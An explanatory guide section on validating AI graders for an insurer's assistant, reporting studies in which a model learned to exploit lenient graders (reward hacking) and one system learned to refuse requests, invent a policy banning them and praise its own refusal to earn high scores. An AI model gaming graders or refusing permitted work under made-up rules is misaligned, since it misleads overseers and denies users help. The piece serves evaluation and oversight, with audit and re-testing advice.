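A grader can be highly accurate on a fixed set of outputs and still be unsafe to train against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with several graders. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate grader marked a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

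Lyu and colleagues could predict which trick the model would exploit first from how often training was likely to reward it:

rewards per step = (responses per step) × (share of responses that use the trick) × (share of those that the grader accepts)

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the grader 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that fools the grader 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses earns less than one. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the grader, the trick with the most expected rewards per step spread first. Ranking the tricks by the grader's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward. The researchers had planted the tricks in the model beforehand because they were otherwise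 too rare, so the experiment doesn't show how often exploitation happens naturally.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared graders trained to imitate a stronger reference grader. Two of them agreed with the reference grader almost equally well on a fixed test, scoring 89.7 and 89.3 out of 100. The first graded without reasoning, and systems trained with it earned increasingly high scores from it but ended up with poor scores from the reference grader. When systems were trained with the second, which reasoned before grading, they scored well with both that grader and the reference grader.

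The second result looked better than it was, because one of the systems trained with a reasoning grader had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that banned them, and add a note praising its own refusal. This earned undeservedly high scores from the reference grader and from GPT-4.1 on a public writing benchmark, where the small system outscored Gemini 2.5.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes checking a system every 20 training steps with a stronger grader from another family, to see whether the training grader increasingly overrates the system. This check can give a useful warning, but the invented policies show that a stronger grader can make the same mistake. The insurer would also need handlers to read replies during training. It shouldn't use the training grader's scores as evidence that the finished assistant is fit to release.

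### How an update breaks the correction

Even if the insurer never trains on the grades, changing the assistant can make the old error rates wrong. Suppose an update makes replies more fluent but less accurate. Only 85% are now fit, and the unfit ones are more convincing, so the grader passes 75% of them instead of 50%. It still passes 97% of fit replies:

| | Before the update | After the update |
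|---|---|---|
| Replies that are fit | 90% | 85% |
| Fit replies that the grader passes | 97% | 97% |
| Unfit replies that the grader passes | 50% | 75% |
| Observed pass rate | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Estimate with the old correction | 90% | 93% |
| Passed replies that are unfit | 5.4% | 12.0% |

The new observed rate is 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.937. The old correction gives (0.937 − 0.50) / 0.47 = 0.93, so the insurer would report a three-point improvement when quality has dropped five points. An alarm set to go off when the pass rate falls would not go off. With the new error rates, the formula gives the right answer, (0.937 − 0.75) / (0.97 − 0.75) = 0.85, but the insurer can't know those rates until handlers mark some of the new replies. Prediction-powered inference would also overestimate quality if it relied on the old marks.

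Good evidence shows that error rates can move in this way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's answers to questions with known answers. When the model being graded was stronger, graders caught considerably fewer of its wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of its right ones. The stronger models were better overall, unlike the insurer's updated assistant, but the result shows that the share of unfit outputs passed can change a lot while the share of fit outputs passed barely changes. The study of graders' shelf life likewise found that graders did worse on newer models' responses.

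### When to test again

Wang and colleagues treat the grader's model version, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold as a single instrument, so validation of one combination doesn't carry over to another. The assistant and its customers matter as well. Different changes call for different tests:

| Event | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or source documents for the assistant | Have handlers mark about 400 of the new replies |
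| New version, prompt or settings for the grader | Run the new grader on replies that handlers have already marked |
| New rubric or company rule | Have handlers re-mark the affected replies, then run the grader again |
| New products or a new group of customers | Have handlers mark a separate sample of those replies |

The second test takes little work because it needs no new marks, as long as the assistant hasn't changed and nobody has tuned the new grader on the same replies.

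Small changes also call for re-testing. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompt of a Qwen model that answered questions from documents. The number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Commey recommends re-evaluating after every change of prompt or model and recording the versions. Some providers update a model without announcing a new version, so the insurer should also rerun its grader on a fixed set of marked replies every week and investigate if the verdicts change more than they normally do between runs.

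Regular audits can catch changes that nobody noticed. A reasonable schedule for the insurer would be:

- **Before releasing a changed assistant:** handlers mark 400 replies, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. If 85% are fit, the margin of error is 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish this from the old 90%. The sample would contain about 60 unfit replies, enough to show that the catch rate had dropped from 50% to 25%.
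- **Every month:** handlers mark 200 replies chosen at random from everything the assistant wrote, without seeing the grades. At the old quality they would find about 20 unfit replies, and after the update about 30.
- **Every six months:** the insurer combines the monthly samples and recalculates the grader's error rates. If nothing has changed, 1,200 replies would include about 120 unfit ones, which puts the margin on the catch rate at about nine points.

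If a monthly audit finds many more unfit replies than the corrected grades predict, the insurer should report the handlers' figure and stop using the old correction. It should also have handlers check passed replies before they go out until a larger sample shows what has changed.
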